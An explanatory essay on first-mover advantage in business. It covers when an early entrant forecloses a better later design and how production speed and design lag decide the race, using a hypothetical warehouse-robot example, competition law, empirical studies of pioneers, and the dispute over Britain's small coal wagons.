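# First-Mover Advantage: When Early Entrants Shut Out Better Designs, and When Fast Production Lets the Best Design Win

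## What it means for an early entrant to shut out a better design

First-mover advantage is the benefit a firm gains by entering a new market early, such as higher profit, a larger share of sales or a longer life. It is never automatic. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery (2012) advise suspicion of anyone who invokes it without naming a plausible mechanism. Some early entrants keep their markets because nobody makes anything better, and others because their head start has made it hard for a better product to get in. The two cases can look alike from outside, since in both the early firm keeps selling and the later one does not.

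Suppose that firm A starts selling a robot that unloads trucks and shelves boxes. It works, and warehouses buy it. A year later, firm B offers a better robot, which does the same job faster and breaks down less often. Three outcomes are then possible.

A may keep the market because its product is still better on the day the buyer chooses. Perhaps A spent the year curing faults, or studied B's prototype and copied the arm. B loses in that case, but buyers do not. (If A copied the arm, the better design has even won, under another firm's name.)

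A may instead keep the market even though B's robot is better. Warehouses keep buying A's robot, or B never gets the parts to build its own, so the better robot is not widely used.

A later entrant may also displace an early one. Maxwell House opened the market for freeze-dried coffee with its Maxim brand, but Nestlé's Taster's Choice overtook it. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) attributes this to better positioning. It also says that Gillette overtook Star, the pioneer in razors, through continuing innovation.

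Foreclosure means keeping a rival out, or too small to matter, by something other than offering the better product. Only the outcome in which A keeps its position against a better robot is foreclosure.

### Foreclosure in law and in economics

Competition law draws nearly the same line. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) interpret the European Union's ban on the abuse of a dominant position. Under the guidelines, a firm may become dominant through its own skill, and the ban does not protect less efficient rivals whose products buyers find less attractive. A dominant firm violates the ban when it departs from "competition on the merits" in a way that can exclude others. Exclusion includes pushing rivals to the margin or limiting their growth, so the ban can apply even if B survives. The Commission also lists first-mover advantage as a possible barrier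 to entry.

American law has a similar test. In *Grinnell*, the Supreme Court contrasted the wilful acquisition or maintenance of monopoly power with growth from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Francis, in *Making Sense of Monopolization*, objects that this makes no sense as a definition, because virtually every business wilfully tries to win share, often with superior products. *Competition and Monopoly*, a Department of Justice report, explains that monopoly power is unlawful only when anticompetitive conduct accompanies it. If A holds the market through a historic accident such as lucky timing, it has broken no rule, even though B's better robot may be just as thoroughly shut out. Foreclosure in the broad sense therefore covers many legal cases, including those in which A did nothing to B.

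Economists often use "foreclosure" more narrowly. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) uses the term for cases where a firm dominant in one market uses its power there to restrict output in another. In one of its examples, a group of railways that owned a key bridge over the Mississippi at Saint Louis excluded competing railways from it, until the Supreme Court ruled against the group in 1912. Foreclosure can be complete, as when the owner refuses to deal, or partial, as when the owner favours some firms over others. A would foreclose B in this sense if it controlled the only supply of a vital gearbox and refused to sell. The Dutch economic policy institute CPB's *Vertical foreclosure policy framework* does not assume in advance that foreclosure is good or bad for welfare, since the exclusive contracts that cause it can also give firms better reasons to invest.

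### The basic concepts

Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), the review that popularized the term, traced the advantages to technological leadership, early capture of scarce assets, and buyers' costs of switching brands. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects. A few simple concepts underlie these sources, some about producers and some about users.

A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover by leaving the market. A café owner who closes down can sell the coffee machine but not the sign with the café's name on it. A's factory is a sunk cost if it can make only A's robot. Once the factory is built, A is better off selling robots at any price that covers parts and wages than stopping. B has not built its factory yet, and will build it only if it expects to earn back the full cost.

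The experience curve describes how unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If cost falls 20% per doubling and the thousandth robot costs $100,000 to make, the two-thousandth costs $80,000 and the four-thousandth costs $64,000.

Spillover, or diffusion, is knowledge gained by one producer that reaches its rivals. A cook who leaves a restaurant and opens another down the street takes the recipes along. In industry, engineers change employers, publish papers, tour plants and take competitors' products apart. Where much knowledge spills over, B starts partway down the learning curve because it can use what A learned from production.

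A product's installed base is the units already in use, or its current users. The printers in a town's homes and offices are an installed base, for example, and the local shops stock cartridges that fit them.

A switching cost is the money, effort or risk a user takes on when changing suppliers. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the example of closing an account at one bank and opening one at another. A warehouse that changes from A's robot to B's must retrain its staff and rewrite the software that directs where the robots put things.

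A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The telephone is the standard example, because a phone is more useful when there are more people to call. The effect can also be indirect. As a computer gains users, programmers write more software for it, which benefits every owner. Similarly, if many people use A's robot, technicians who can repair it might be easy to find.

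Switching costs and network effects are easy to confuse because both discourage users from switching. A warehouse that switches to a new design must pay to retrain its staff whether or not other warehouses switch too. But a user who switches loses the benefits of a network only if the other users stay behind.

Both can produce lock-in, in which users stay with a product although they would choose another if everyone could start afresh. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes how customers, and sometimes entire markets, become bound to early choices. Lock-in affects users, while foreclosure affects the rival, and either can occur without the other. If every warehouse with A's robot is locked in, but nine in ten warehouses have not yet bought a robot, B can still do very well among those nine. Its entry may even be easier than usual because, as Klemperer argues, a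 firm that must charge everyone the same price tends to set it high when many of its customers cannot leave, and an entrant can undercut that price to win new customers. In the gearbox case, A shuts B out even though no users are locked in.

A locked-in user may be right to stay with A, for example if retraining would cost a warehouse more than B's robot would save it. Klemperer accepts that the difficulty of entry may be broadly efficient once switching costs exist, but still counts it as a loss to society.

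### Who was first, and what counts as better

A first mover is the first firm, or one of the first few, to sell a working product in a new market. A second mover enters after the first mover has begun selling, and so can learn from it. These definitions are harder to apply to a real industry.

The firm that invents a product is often not the one that sells it, and a third may sell it in quantity. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) therefore separates the inventor, who develops the patents or important technologies, from the "product pioneer", who builds the first working model, and the "market pioneer", who makes the first sale. In its example, the mainframe computer, many firms could claim a share in the invention during the Second World War. The University of Pennsylvania built the first working model, the ENIAC. Remington-Rand made the first sale, of a Univac to the Census Bureau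 in 1951. IBM sold its first machine in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955. The paper also reports the historian Alfred Chandler's finding that the firm that commits resources to large-scale production tends to lead, whether or not it was the pioneer. This matters when asking what fast production does for an early entrant, because the first to sell and the first to sell at scale may be different firms with opposite interests.

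Which firm counts as first also depends on how broadly one defines the market. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a later entrant in copiers, but Lieberman and Montgomery disagree because Xerox pioneered *plain-paper* copiers, which they regard as the relevant market. The same firm can be early in one country and late in another. Gordon's held the pioneer's position for gin in Britain, while Beefeater was the first to establish a premium gin in the United States. Lieberman (2010), in *First mover advantage*, notes that the available data may go back only to the first firm that succeeded, omitting earlier failures. According to the UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, several celebrated pioneers were not first: Pampers was not the first disposable diaper, and Microsoft bought its early operating system, DOS, from someone else.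 Lieberman abandoned an empirical study of the subject over such questions, including whether a firm that enters two days after another is also a first mover.

A better design is a product that would give users more value for its full cost than the existing one *if both were produced and used on the same scale*. The condition matters because producing more can lower a firm's costs. Suppose A's robot is worth $50,000 to a warehouse over its life, and after a year of production each one costs A $30,000 to make. B's robot is worth $60,000 and would also cost $30,000 if B had made as many, but B has made only a quarter as many. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of production and there is no spillover, each robot costs B about $47,000. If both firms sell at cost, the warehouse gains $20,000 by choosing A and about $13,000 by choosing B, so it reasonably chooses A even though B's design is better.

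If B reaches half of A's cumulative output while A's cost stays the same, B's unit cost falls to $37,500, the warehouse's gain from buying B's robot rises to $22,500, and B's robot becomes the better purchase. B's robot was already the better design before its cost fell, so the engineer was right to prefer it, but the buyer was also right that A's robot was the better purchase at the time.

This makes foreclosure hard to prove. If B never reaches A's scale, nobody observes what its robot would have cost at that scale, and any failed entrant can say that its product would have been cheaper in volume. The comparison must also exclude switching costs, because otherwise any product with locked-in users would count as better by definition. Users may also disagree about which product is better. Lieberman and Montgomery distinguish markets where buyers rank products similarly from markets where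 tastes differ. If large warehouses prefer B's robot and small ones prefer A's, both firms can survive, and there is no single better design for A to shut out.

### Two claims about speed

If robots become much quicker to produce, perhaps because factories are easier to build or because robots do part of the work of making robots, this could help either A or B. The argument for each starts from a true premise.

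According to the first view, speed strengthens the early entrant. Warehouses want only a limited number of robots at any one time. If A needs ten years to supply them all, most of the market is still open when B arrives after one year. If A needs six months, nearly every warehouse that wants a robot already has one by then, and most of the sales left are replacements. The staff also know A's machine, and A's costs have fallen as it has produced more. On this view, B's design matters less the faster A can build.

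The opposite claim is that fast production helps a latecomer with a better design, because whatever lets A build quickly may let B build quickly too. A firm that starts a year behind can stay behind for decades when production is slow, however good its product. If production is fast, B can go from a handful of robots to a full range of customers soon after its design is ready, which reduces A's lead in units to a short head start. Lieberman uses similar reasoning to advise that established firms able to scale up production quickly may do best to watch a new market and enter when its rapid growth begins. The European Commission cautions that a high share of a fast-growing market with short innovation cycles may not last, although a share that stays high over time can still be a sign of dominance.

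The two claims do not contradict each other. A may fill the market quickly and B may then grow quickly, and the result depends on what stands in B's way when it arrives. Several forces decide this:

- The sooner B's design is ready, compared with the time A needs to fill the market, the more buyers B finds without a robot.
- Robots that wear out or fall out of date quickly reopen the market, because each replacement is a sale that B can win.
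- B can grow fast only if it can get factories, parts and money, and A may have bought them up or contracted for them first.
- Experience lowers A's costs ahead of B's, and spillover brings the two back together.
- High switching costs hold A's customers, unless they can run a few of B's robots alongside A's and change over gradually.
- A strong network effect draws new buyers to the robot that others already own, unless B's robot can use the same software and spare parts.
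- Data from robots at work may help A improve its product faster than B can, if B has too few in use to learn as much.
- A can reinvest its early earnings in still more capacity, which prolongs its lead, or in a redesign, which may remove B's advantage altogether.
- The wider the gap in quality between the two robots, the more of these obstacles B can overcome.

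## How first movers have fared on average

In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools and consultants taught firms to enter markets first. In their 1988 review, Lieberman and Montgomery asked whether the evidence supported that advice. They compared first movers' advantages in technology, scarce assets and switching costs with four disadvantages that each help later entrants.

Followers benefit from the pioneer's spending on research and on teaching buyers what the product is for. They can wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. A new technology may then let them enter the market while bypassing the pioneer's strengths, and the pioneer may respond slowly if it has sunk its money into the old one. Lieberman and Montgomery later gave the example of Docutel, which made the original automatic teller machines. When banks began to need electronic transfers, computer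 systems replaced its machines, and Docutel was left out. They also cite the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65% of the pioneer's cost and duplicated 60% of them within four years.

Lieberman and Montgomery's 1988 review also criticized how researchers had studied first movers. As the UCLA Anderson Review recounts, samples of "pioneers" included many firms that had entered after the real first mover failed. Many researchers took a large market share as proof that entering first was an advantage, although any first entrant has the whole market until a second firm arrives. Few had looked at profits. Lieberman and Montgomery asked for studies of profit, comparisons between firms of similar strength, and an agreed definition of a first mover.

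### The market-share studies

Most of the early evidence came from a database called PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), in which companies described their own business units. Robinson and Fornell (1985) used it to study 371 consumer-goods businesses. Pioneers held 29% of their markets on average, early followers 17% and late entrants 12%. Robinson (1988) found similar shares of 29%, 21% and 15% among 1,209 industrial businesses. Urban and colleagues (1986) used a different private database and estimated that the second brand in a market gets 71% as much share as the pioneer, and the third brand 58%.

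Golder and Tellis pointed out that these results rested on weak data. PIMS covered only businesses that still existed. The businesses classified themselves, and 52% said they were "one of the pioneers", including several competitors in the same product category. Somebody who joined a successful company decades after its launch may sincerely but wrongly believe that it was first.

When Robinson and Fornell took account of product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors, the effect of pioneering on market share became slightly negative, though not statistically significant. Early entry may have allowed pioneers to build better products and better-known brands, in which case the advantage was real and came through those products and brands. Or the pioneers may have been good firms that would have done well anyway. Data from a single point in time cannot show which explanation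 is right.

Many readers also took a 1983 list in the trade magazine *Advertising Age* as proof of pioneer advantage. The list showed that 19 of the 25 brands that led their product categories in 1923 still led sixty years later. Golder and Tellis traced the origins of 12 of these categories and found only one, vegetable shortening, in which the long-lived leader (Crisco) had also been the first to sell. Kodak led in cameras for generations, but it entered the market almost fifty years after the first camera went on sale. Firms can evidently hold a market for a very long time, but most of those on the list had not won theirs by being first.

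### Counting the pioneers that failed

Survivor bias can make pioneering look better than it is when a sample contains only surviving firms. Suppose ten markets each have one pioneer and one follower. Five pioneers fail, and the other five each end up with 30% of their market. Two followers fail, and the other eight each end up with 20%. A survey of the surviving firms finds an average share of 30% for pioneers and 20% for followers, so pioneers appear to have a ten-percentage-point advantage. Counting each failed firm as having a share of zero changes the averages to 15% for pioneers and 16% for followers.

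The bias depends on which firms fail. If five followers had failed as well, the full averages would have been 15% for pioneers and 10% for followers, the same ratio as in the survey. In that case, leaving out the failures would raise both averages but would not create the pioneers' lead.

Golder and Tellis avoided the problem by using records from when each market was new. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books, and preferred accounts by outsiders to the recollections of people at the firms. For example, in the 1960s *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's as a pioneer of restaurant franchising and the most fabulous success among restaurant chains. A survey of today's restaurant chains would probably miss it.

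Golder and Tellis studied 36 product categories in detail, divided into three groups. The first contained 17 fairly recent consumer products, such as microwave ovens and light beer. The second contained the 12 categories from the *Advertising Age* list. The third contained seven categories with famous pioneers, such as Xerox and Polaroid, and so favoured the view that pioneers succeed. They counted a pioneer as having failed if sales under its original brand name ended. They also identified the early leader in each category, the firm with the largest share during the market's early growth.

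| | Market pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

Of the pioneers of durable goods, 67% failed, compared with 28% of the pioneers of nondurable goods. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led its market for only five years. The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers overall, and five years after them in the postwar categories.

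Failed firms account for about half of the gap between this 10% share and the roughly 30% found in earlier studies, since surviving pioneers averaged 19%. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to firms being wrongly classified as pioneers. Urban and colleagues, for example, treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years earlier. The early leaders' 28% share nearly matches the share PIMS reported for "pioneers", which suggests that many businesses calling themselves pioneers were actually early leaders.

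The comparison in the table favors early leaders, however. A firm counts as an early leader only if it was already winning when its market took off, so the definition accounts for part of the low failure rate. Hundreds of other firms may have entered at the same time with the same plan and lost. The figures therefore do not show that a firm improves its chances by waiting 13 years.

The 47% failure rate also needs a comparison, because new entrants of every kind often fail. Kalyanaram and colleagues (1995) reviewed the research on order of entry and concluded that entry order had no relation to long-term survival. The results also depend on how Golder and Tellis defined each market, as the dispute over Xerox shows, although they found no stronger rewards for pioneers in their narrower categories, such as diet cola and dandruff shampoo. On the other hand, they studied only products that eventually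 caught on. Including firms that pioneered products nobody wanted would have made the record worse.

### What happens when researchers change the test

VanderWerf and Mahon (1997) approached the disagreement from another side, in *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage*. Instead of collecting new data on firms, they collected earlier tests and asked what kind of test finds an advantage. According to Lieberman and Montgomery (1998), in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, their sample contained 90 tests from 22 studies. VanderWerf and Mahon checked each test for four questionable practices:

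- measuring success by market share
- choosing particular industries to study, which might be ones where pioneers were known to do well
- leaving out any measure of how strong the entrants were as competitors
- leaving out firms that had failed

A test with all four had a 99% chance of finding that pioneers did better, while a test with none had an 8% chance, no more than random error would produce. Using market share had an especially strong effect. The near-unanimity of the early literature was therefore due in large part to how researchers had set up their tests. Pioneers may still have an advantage in profit or survival, since a test can miss a modest effect and profits vary for many reasons besides the date of entry.

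VanderWerf and Mahon found little evidence that survivor bias mattered, while Golder and Tellis attributed half of the gap in market share to it. The two results can both be right, because VanderWerf and Mahon looked at whether a test finds an advantage, and Golder and Tellis looked at how large the pioneer's share is. If followers fail about as often as pioneers, leaving out the failures raises both groups' average share but seldom changes which group is ahead.

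Boulding and Christen then examined profit in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?* (2003). They again used PIMS data, with separate samples of consumer and industrial businesses, and accounted for firms choosing when to enter. Pioneers still had the familiar advantage with customers, but they also had higher costs than later entrants, which outweighed that advantage in the long run. Pioneers earned more than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less after that.

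This fits poorly with the idea that a head start in production keeps costs low, because the firms with the longest experience had higher costs. Going first may still have been the right choice for those firms. Suppose that pioneering brings a firm an extra $10 million a year for 13 years and then costs it $10 million a year forever. At an interest rate of 8%, the early gains are worth about $79 million at the start and the later losses about $46 million. The firm comes out ahead, even though it is doing worse than its followers in year 20. Boulding and Christen also found that patents, a strong market position and customers who learn little about the product over time help pioneers, and that together they can make the profit advantage last.

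In most other studies too, early entry had a clear effect on market share and an uncertain one on profit. Even in money-market funds, which are easy to imitate, Makadok (1998) found average shares of 29% for the first mover, 19% for the second and 6% for the third. Cui and Lui (2005) studied 4,480 firms in China and found a small advantage in market share but little in profit. Luo and Peng (1998) studied a much smaller sample of foreign-owned manufacturers in China and found that earlier entrants earned higher returns on sales and equity. But in their first three years of operation, the early entrants had earned little more than half the return on investment of late ones. That is roughly the reverse of what Boulding and Christen found, so the timing of the rewards may well differ between settings.

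### Markets and technologies that change at different speeds

An average across products as different as vegetable shortening and video recorders may not describe either one. Suarez and Lanzolla argued in *Harvard Business Review* in 2005 that the studies for and against first-mover advantage more or less cancel out, and that researchers should instead study the conditions that favor first movers. *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory* (Suarez and Lanzolla, 2007) gives the full argument. It distinguishes how fast the technology changes from how fast the market changes. A pioneer has the best chance when both change slowly.

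Each advance in technology gives a newcomer a chance to offer something better and makes some of the pioneer's equipment and knowledge obsolete. Lieberman and Montgomery add that the danger to the pioneer is greatest when customers agree about what counts as better, because the pioneer can then lose them all.

A slowly growing market is supposed to help the pioneer by giving it time to find and serve each new group of buyers. When demand surges, the pioneer may be unable to supply everyone, and rivals can take the customers it turns away.

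A market can grow quickly while its technology changes slowly. Zawya's *First mover truths* gives the example of the Sony Walkman, which went on sale in 1979. Its basic design stayed the same for a decade, while sales reached about 40 million in under ten years. Sony still led the market when Golder and Tellis did their research, but they name Panasonic, which entered in 1970, as the pioneer of the personal stereo. The Walkman can therefore be cited either as a first mover that won or as a second mover that overtook the pioneer.

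There is better evidence on how changing technology affects pioneers than on how changing markets do. Golder and Tellis suggested that pioneers of durable goods fail so often because the technology of such goods changes more. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* examines the same kind of difference across 36 product categories by measuring "vintage effects", the benefit a later entrant gets from starting with newer technology. Pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often where these effects were large.

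A study of European mobile operators by Gómez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2016) comes closer to a before-and-after test. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that the pioneers of 2G, the generation of phones used mainly for calls and text messages, had an advantage in both market share and profit. Both advantages disappeared when 3G brought faster mobile data, even though the pioneers entered the new generation with more customers than their rivals. The study covers only one industry and one change of generation, but its result matches the theory's prediction.

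The effect of market growth is less clear. Szymanski and colleagues (1995) found that the pioneer's advantage in market share was larger in faster-growing markets, and Cui and Lui found the same in China. Neither result fits the claim that slow growth favours the pioneer. This may be partly because both results concern market share rather than profit. In Cui and Lui's data, pioneers in fast-growing industries gained share without earning higher profits, as one would expect if they had to spend heavily to keep up with demand.

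### How long a head start lasts

*Entry Timing Advantages*, the introduction to a journal's special issue on the subject, describes a shift among researchers from asking only who came first to studying the order of entry and the length of the lead. Suarez, Grodal and Gotsopoulos (2015) found that entering during a certain window of opportunity led to an advantage more reliably than being first.

Such a window could exist because new industries often begin with many competing designs and then settle on one that suits most customers at a reasonable cost. A firm that enters as the industry settles avoids paying for the failed experiments, as Lieberman and Montgomery note, and much of the market is still open to it. A firm that waits longer faces rivals already producing the accepted design in quantity. Golder and Tellis's early leaders fit the first case, since many entered late and then committed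 large resources to building the market.

Over the twentieth century, competitors began following pioneers into new markets much sooner. Agarwal and Gort (2001) studied 46 major product innovations and found that the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986.

Vakratsas and colleagues (2003) confirmed that followers enter sooner in newer product categories. This should weaken first movers, because Huff and Robinson (1994) found that a longer lead before competitors arrive gives the pioneer a larger advantage in market share. But Vakratsas and colleagues also found that entering sooner did not fully make up for entering second.

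However, comparing these leads in years may be misleading. A firm that can equip a factory and reach most of its customers within three years may gain as much from a short lead as a Victorian manufacturer gained from thirty years. Agarwal and Gort's figures show that rivals arrive sooner, but not how much of the market is still open by then.

### The comparison nobody can observe

All of these studies compare pioneers with followers, but a firm deciding whether to go first needs to compare its own results if it enters now with its own results if it waits. Suppose A enters first and ends up with 30% of the market, while B enters second and ends up with 20%. By the usual method, the benefit of entering early is ten percentage points. But if A would have reached 40% by waiting a year and fixing its robot's faults, going first reduced its share by ten points. If A would have reached only 10%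 by waiting, going first increased its share by twenty points.

Cirik and Makadok (2023) argue that the standard comparison has made it impossible to tell whether going first brings an advantage or reflects strengths the pioneer already had. They propose also asking how the pioneer's business would have fared if it had not gone first. That is the right question, but no records contain the answer, and nobody can randomly assign firms to enter first or second.

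Researchers have tested whether pioneers are simply better firms. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study by Robinson, Fornell and Sullivan (1992) of 171 entrants, most of them new ventures of large American companies. The pioneers had different skills from the followers but were no stronger overall, and firms that were good at marketing tended to enter later. Murthi and colleagues (1996) still found an advantage in market share after accounting for differences in managers' skill. Prior strength therefore probably does not explain all of the pioneers' lead in market share. It could still explain much of what happens to an individual firm, particularly a small start-up, since these samples consist largely of established companies.

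In a 2026 interview with the UCLA Anderson Review, Lieberman concluded that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". Many of them disappear, and he thinks researchers have still not found a proper way to account for those. He accepts that being first is better in some circumstances. In his view, a small start-up, unlike an established giant, has little choice but to pioneer a market or a niche within one. He also suspects luck matters more than researchers like to admit.

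That verdict is about whether pioneers win, not whether better designs lose. The statistics record a failed pioneer if A goes out of business because B's robot is better, but also if A has the better robot, runs out of money, and loses the market to B's worse one. The second case is plausible, since the marketing scholar Gregory Carpenter observes in Kellogg Insight's *The Second Mover Advantage* that pioneers are often short of funds and that competitors with more resources then win the market the pioneer created.

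Successful pioneers are just as hard to interpret. Denstadli and colleagues (2005) studied discount grocery chains in Trondheim, Norway, and found that the pioneer kept an advantage with shoppers although the chains' stores were essentially alike. A head start was enough to win there between equal products, but the study does not show whether it would have been enough against a clearly better chain. In the 12 categories for which *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* has data on what buyers value, pioneers did worse where quality mattered more and better where variety mattered more. One would expect this if better products usually succeed even when they arrive later, but the data describe how much buyers care about quality, not which firm's product was better. Researchers have compared the quality of rival products directly in some markets with network effects, where a head start ought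 to be hardest to overcome.

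## Production speed against design lag

The value of a head start depends on how much the first mover can build before a rival arrives. A simple race between A and B, using hypothetical numbers, illustrates this.

### The race

A launches its robot with one unit in use, and the number in use doubles every *a* months. After a design lag of *T* months, B launches a better robot, also with one unit in use, and its number doubles every *b* months. *b* is shorter than *a*, perhaps because warehouses prefer B's robot or because it is easier to build. Both numbers keep doubling until the market reaches saturation, when warehouses have all the robots they want.

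After *t* months, A's stock has doubled *t*/*a* times and B's has doubled (*t* − *T*)/*b* times. B catches up when these numbers are equal, at *t* = *aT*/(*a* − *b*), by which time A's stock has doubled *T*/(*a* − *b*) times. If the market fills before then, A finishes with more robots in use, so B finishes ahead only if the market holds more than twice the stock A has at that point.

Suppose firm A doubles its stock of robots every 12 months and firm B every 10, with a design lag of 12 months for B. A has two robots when B sells its first. After four years A has 16 robots and B about 12. After six years each has 64, and B leads from then on. B therefore finishes ahead only if the market has room for more than 128 robots. A warehouse market for a million robots fills after about 17 years, and B has 83% of it.

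If both firms produce ten times faster, A's stock doubles every 1.2 months and B's every month, but the design lag is still 12 months. A has 1,024 robots when B sells its first. B would still catch up after six years, as it would at the slower speed, but by then each stock would have doubled 60 times and each firm would have more than a billion billion robots. Any real market fills long before that. A market for a million robots fills within two years, when B has fewer than 4,000 of them.

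If the design lag also becomes ten times shorter, the result is the same as in the original case. B arrives after 1.2 months and catches up after about seven months, when each firm's stock has doubled six times to 64 robots. In the market for a million robots, B again finishes with 83%, this time in under two years.

So speed alone does not decide the race. What matters is the ratio of the design lag to the doubling time, together with how much faster B grows than A. The formula shows this when rewritten as (*T*/*a*) ÷ (1 − *b*/*a*). The first part is the design lag measured in A's doubling times, and the second depends only on the ratio of the two growth rates. With B's doubling time at five-sixths of A's, as above, the results are:

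| Design lag, in A's doubling times | Doublings before B draws level | Robots each firm then has | B leads at saturation if the market exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | 64 | 128 |
| 2 | 12 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| 3 | 18 | 262,144 | 524,288 |
| 4 | 24 | about 17 million | about 34 million |

The market size B needs to win grows very quickly with its lag. In a market for a million robots, B can still win if it arrives up to a little more than three doubling times after A. That is over three years if A doubles every year, but less than four months if A doubles every 1.2 months.

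A much better design can make up for a longer lag if its quality makes it spread faster. If B doubles in half the time A needs but starts ten of A's doubling times later, it needs a market of about two million robots to catch up, which is large but not absurd. If B only matches A's growth rate, it never catches up, and ends up with a third of the market after a lag of one doubling time and less than 0.1% after a lag of ten.

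The first section's claim that fast production protects A therefore depends on the design lag staying fixed, while its claim that fast production helps B depends on the lag shrinking too. Either can be right, depending on what B is doing during the lag. If B's engineers are mostly waiting for prototypes, a factory that makes robots faster will probably deliver prototypes faster too. But if they are waiting for a safety regulator, or testing whether a joint survives two years of use, faster factories do little to help.

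### After the market fills

If B loses the race, it can still win the replacement sales when A's robots wear out. Suppose every robot lasts ten years and warehouses can switch to B's at no extra cost.

Fast production changes when those sales come. If A's stock doubles every 1.2 months until the market fills, about 97% of its robots are less than six months old at that point. Warehouses then replace almost nothing for nine and a half years, and nearly all their robots in the following six months. Real robots would not all fail on schedule, so replacement would be more gradual. Even so, B might have to maintain a factory and staff for years with very few customers, and a small firm may well run out of money before enough replacement sales arrive.

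Warehouses might also scrap A's robots before they wear out. In the standard account, given by the economist W. E. G. Salter in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960), an owner should scrap a working machine only if the full cost of the new one, including its purchase, is below the running cost of the old one. The old machine's purchase price doesn't count because it is a sunk cost.

Suppose a warehouse already owns A's robot, which costs $6 an hour to run. B's robot costs only $4 an hour to run, but the warehouse would have to buy it. If B's robot costs $80,000 and works for 20,000 hours, the purchase price adds $4 an hour (ignoring interest), for a full cost of $8. The warehouse therefore keeps A's robot until it wears out and must be replaced. If the purchase price of a new robot from A also adds $4 an hour, its full cost is $10, and the warehouse chooses B's.

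Cheaper production can make it worthwhile to replace machines that are already installed. If it cuts the capital cost of B's robot to $1 an hour, the robot's full cost falls to $5. That is less than the $6 it costs just to run A's robot, so the warehouse scraps A's robot at once, even if it is nearly new. The warehouse saves money by switching whenever the capital cost of B's robot is below $2 an hour, the amount B's robot saves in running costs.

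This can reverse the result of the fast race. A filled a market of a million robots within two years, leaving B with fewer than 4,000. If B's full cost is $8 an hour, B must wait for A's robots to wear out. If the cost is $5, every warehouse operator wants to replace A's robots immediately, and B's stock can go on doubling every month. Eight more doublings would supply the whole market, so A's robots would be gone about eight months after they filled it.

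Fast production can still be expensive, however. A factory might assemble robots very quickly from expensive motors and gearboxes, in which case A could fill the market fast and then keep it for ten years. A can also defend its robots if part of their running cost is a payment to A. If $1.50 of the $6 is A's profit on software and repairs, A can give up that profit and bring the running cost down to $4.50. The warehouse then keeps A's robot but pays less to run it than it did before B arrived.

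In *Path Dependence*, Puffert calls the survival of old equipment for this reason the most trivial form of path dependence. Path dependence means that outcomes depend on past events as well as current conditions. This form is trivial because it can last only as long as the equipment does, but some old designs have lasted much longer.

### Britain's small coal wagons

In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the "silly little bobtailed carriages" that carried coal on British railways. Larger wagons were cheaper to operate, but the tracks, terminals and shunting yards of the oldest railway system suited small ones. Veblen thought Britain's early start had become a disadvantage, because its existing infrastructure made better designs harder to adopt. A country that built its railways later could choose larger wagons from the start.

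*Reassessing Technological Backwardness* (1995), Va Nee Van Vleck's summary of a doctoral dissertation on the wagons, lists later economists who used them as an example, including Charles Kindleberger in a 1961 article on obsolescence. The dissertation argued that these economists were wrong and that the wagons were not backward at all.

*Delivering Coal by Road and Rail in Britain* (Van Vleck, 1997) considers the whole journey from mine to customer and concludes that the small wagon was the better design for the British market, so no better design was being shut out. Small wagons may have raised some of the railways' costs, but they reduced the need for expensive delivery by road. A village merchant who sells ten tons of coal a week can take a ten-ton wagon at the local station. If the coal came in forty-ton wagons, the merchant would have to store a month's supply or cart it from a larger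 depot.

In *The efficiency of Britain's silly little bobtailed coal wagons* (1999), Peter Scott disputed both halves of the argument. As Puffert reports, Scott presented evidence that few coal users benefited from small deliveries. The wagons were also in poor condition, with outdated brakes and lubrication. Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and earned a return of about 24% a year for society as a whole. Van Vleck replied with *In Defense (Again) of “Silly Little Bobtailed” Coal Wagons* (1999).

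According to Puffert, Van Vleck estimated smaller savings than Scott mainly because Van Vleck assumed that the wagons' ownership and regulation would stay the same, while Scott let both change. Scott's argument about whether the system suited Britain is stronger, since the case for small wagons depends on customers who wanted small deliveries. But Van Vleck's assumption better matches the choice a railway manager faced, because no railway could change the law.

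Scott's explanation for the wagons' survival starts from something like Salter's rule. Britain had already paid for its wagons and sidings, so new ones had to save enough in running costs to cover their full price. A 24% return suggests that they would have done so comfortably for the country as a whole. But the railways could not collect that return because collieries and other private firms owned many of the wagons. By law, the railways had to carry these wagons at set rates, however old they were, or pay their owners heavy compensation.

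Compensation would have the same effect on the robots. When B's full cost is $5 an hour and A's running cost is $6, a warehouse scraps A's robot. If the law makes the warehouse pay A $2 for each hour of use that A's robot loses, switching costs $7 an hour and the warehouse keeps the old robot. The compensation uses up no steel or labor, so replacement is still worthwhile for society, but the warehouse no longer gains from it.

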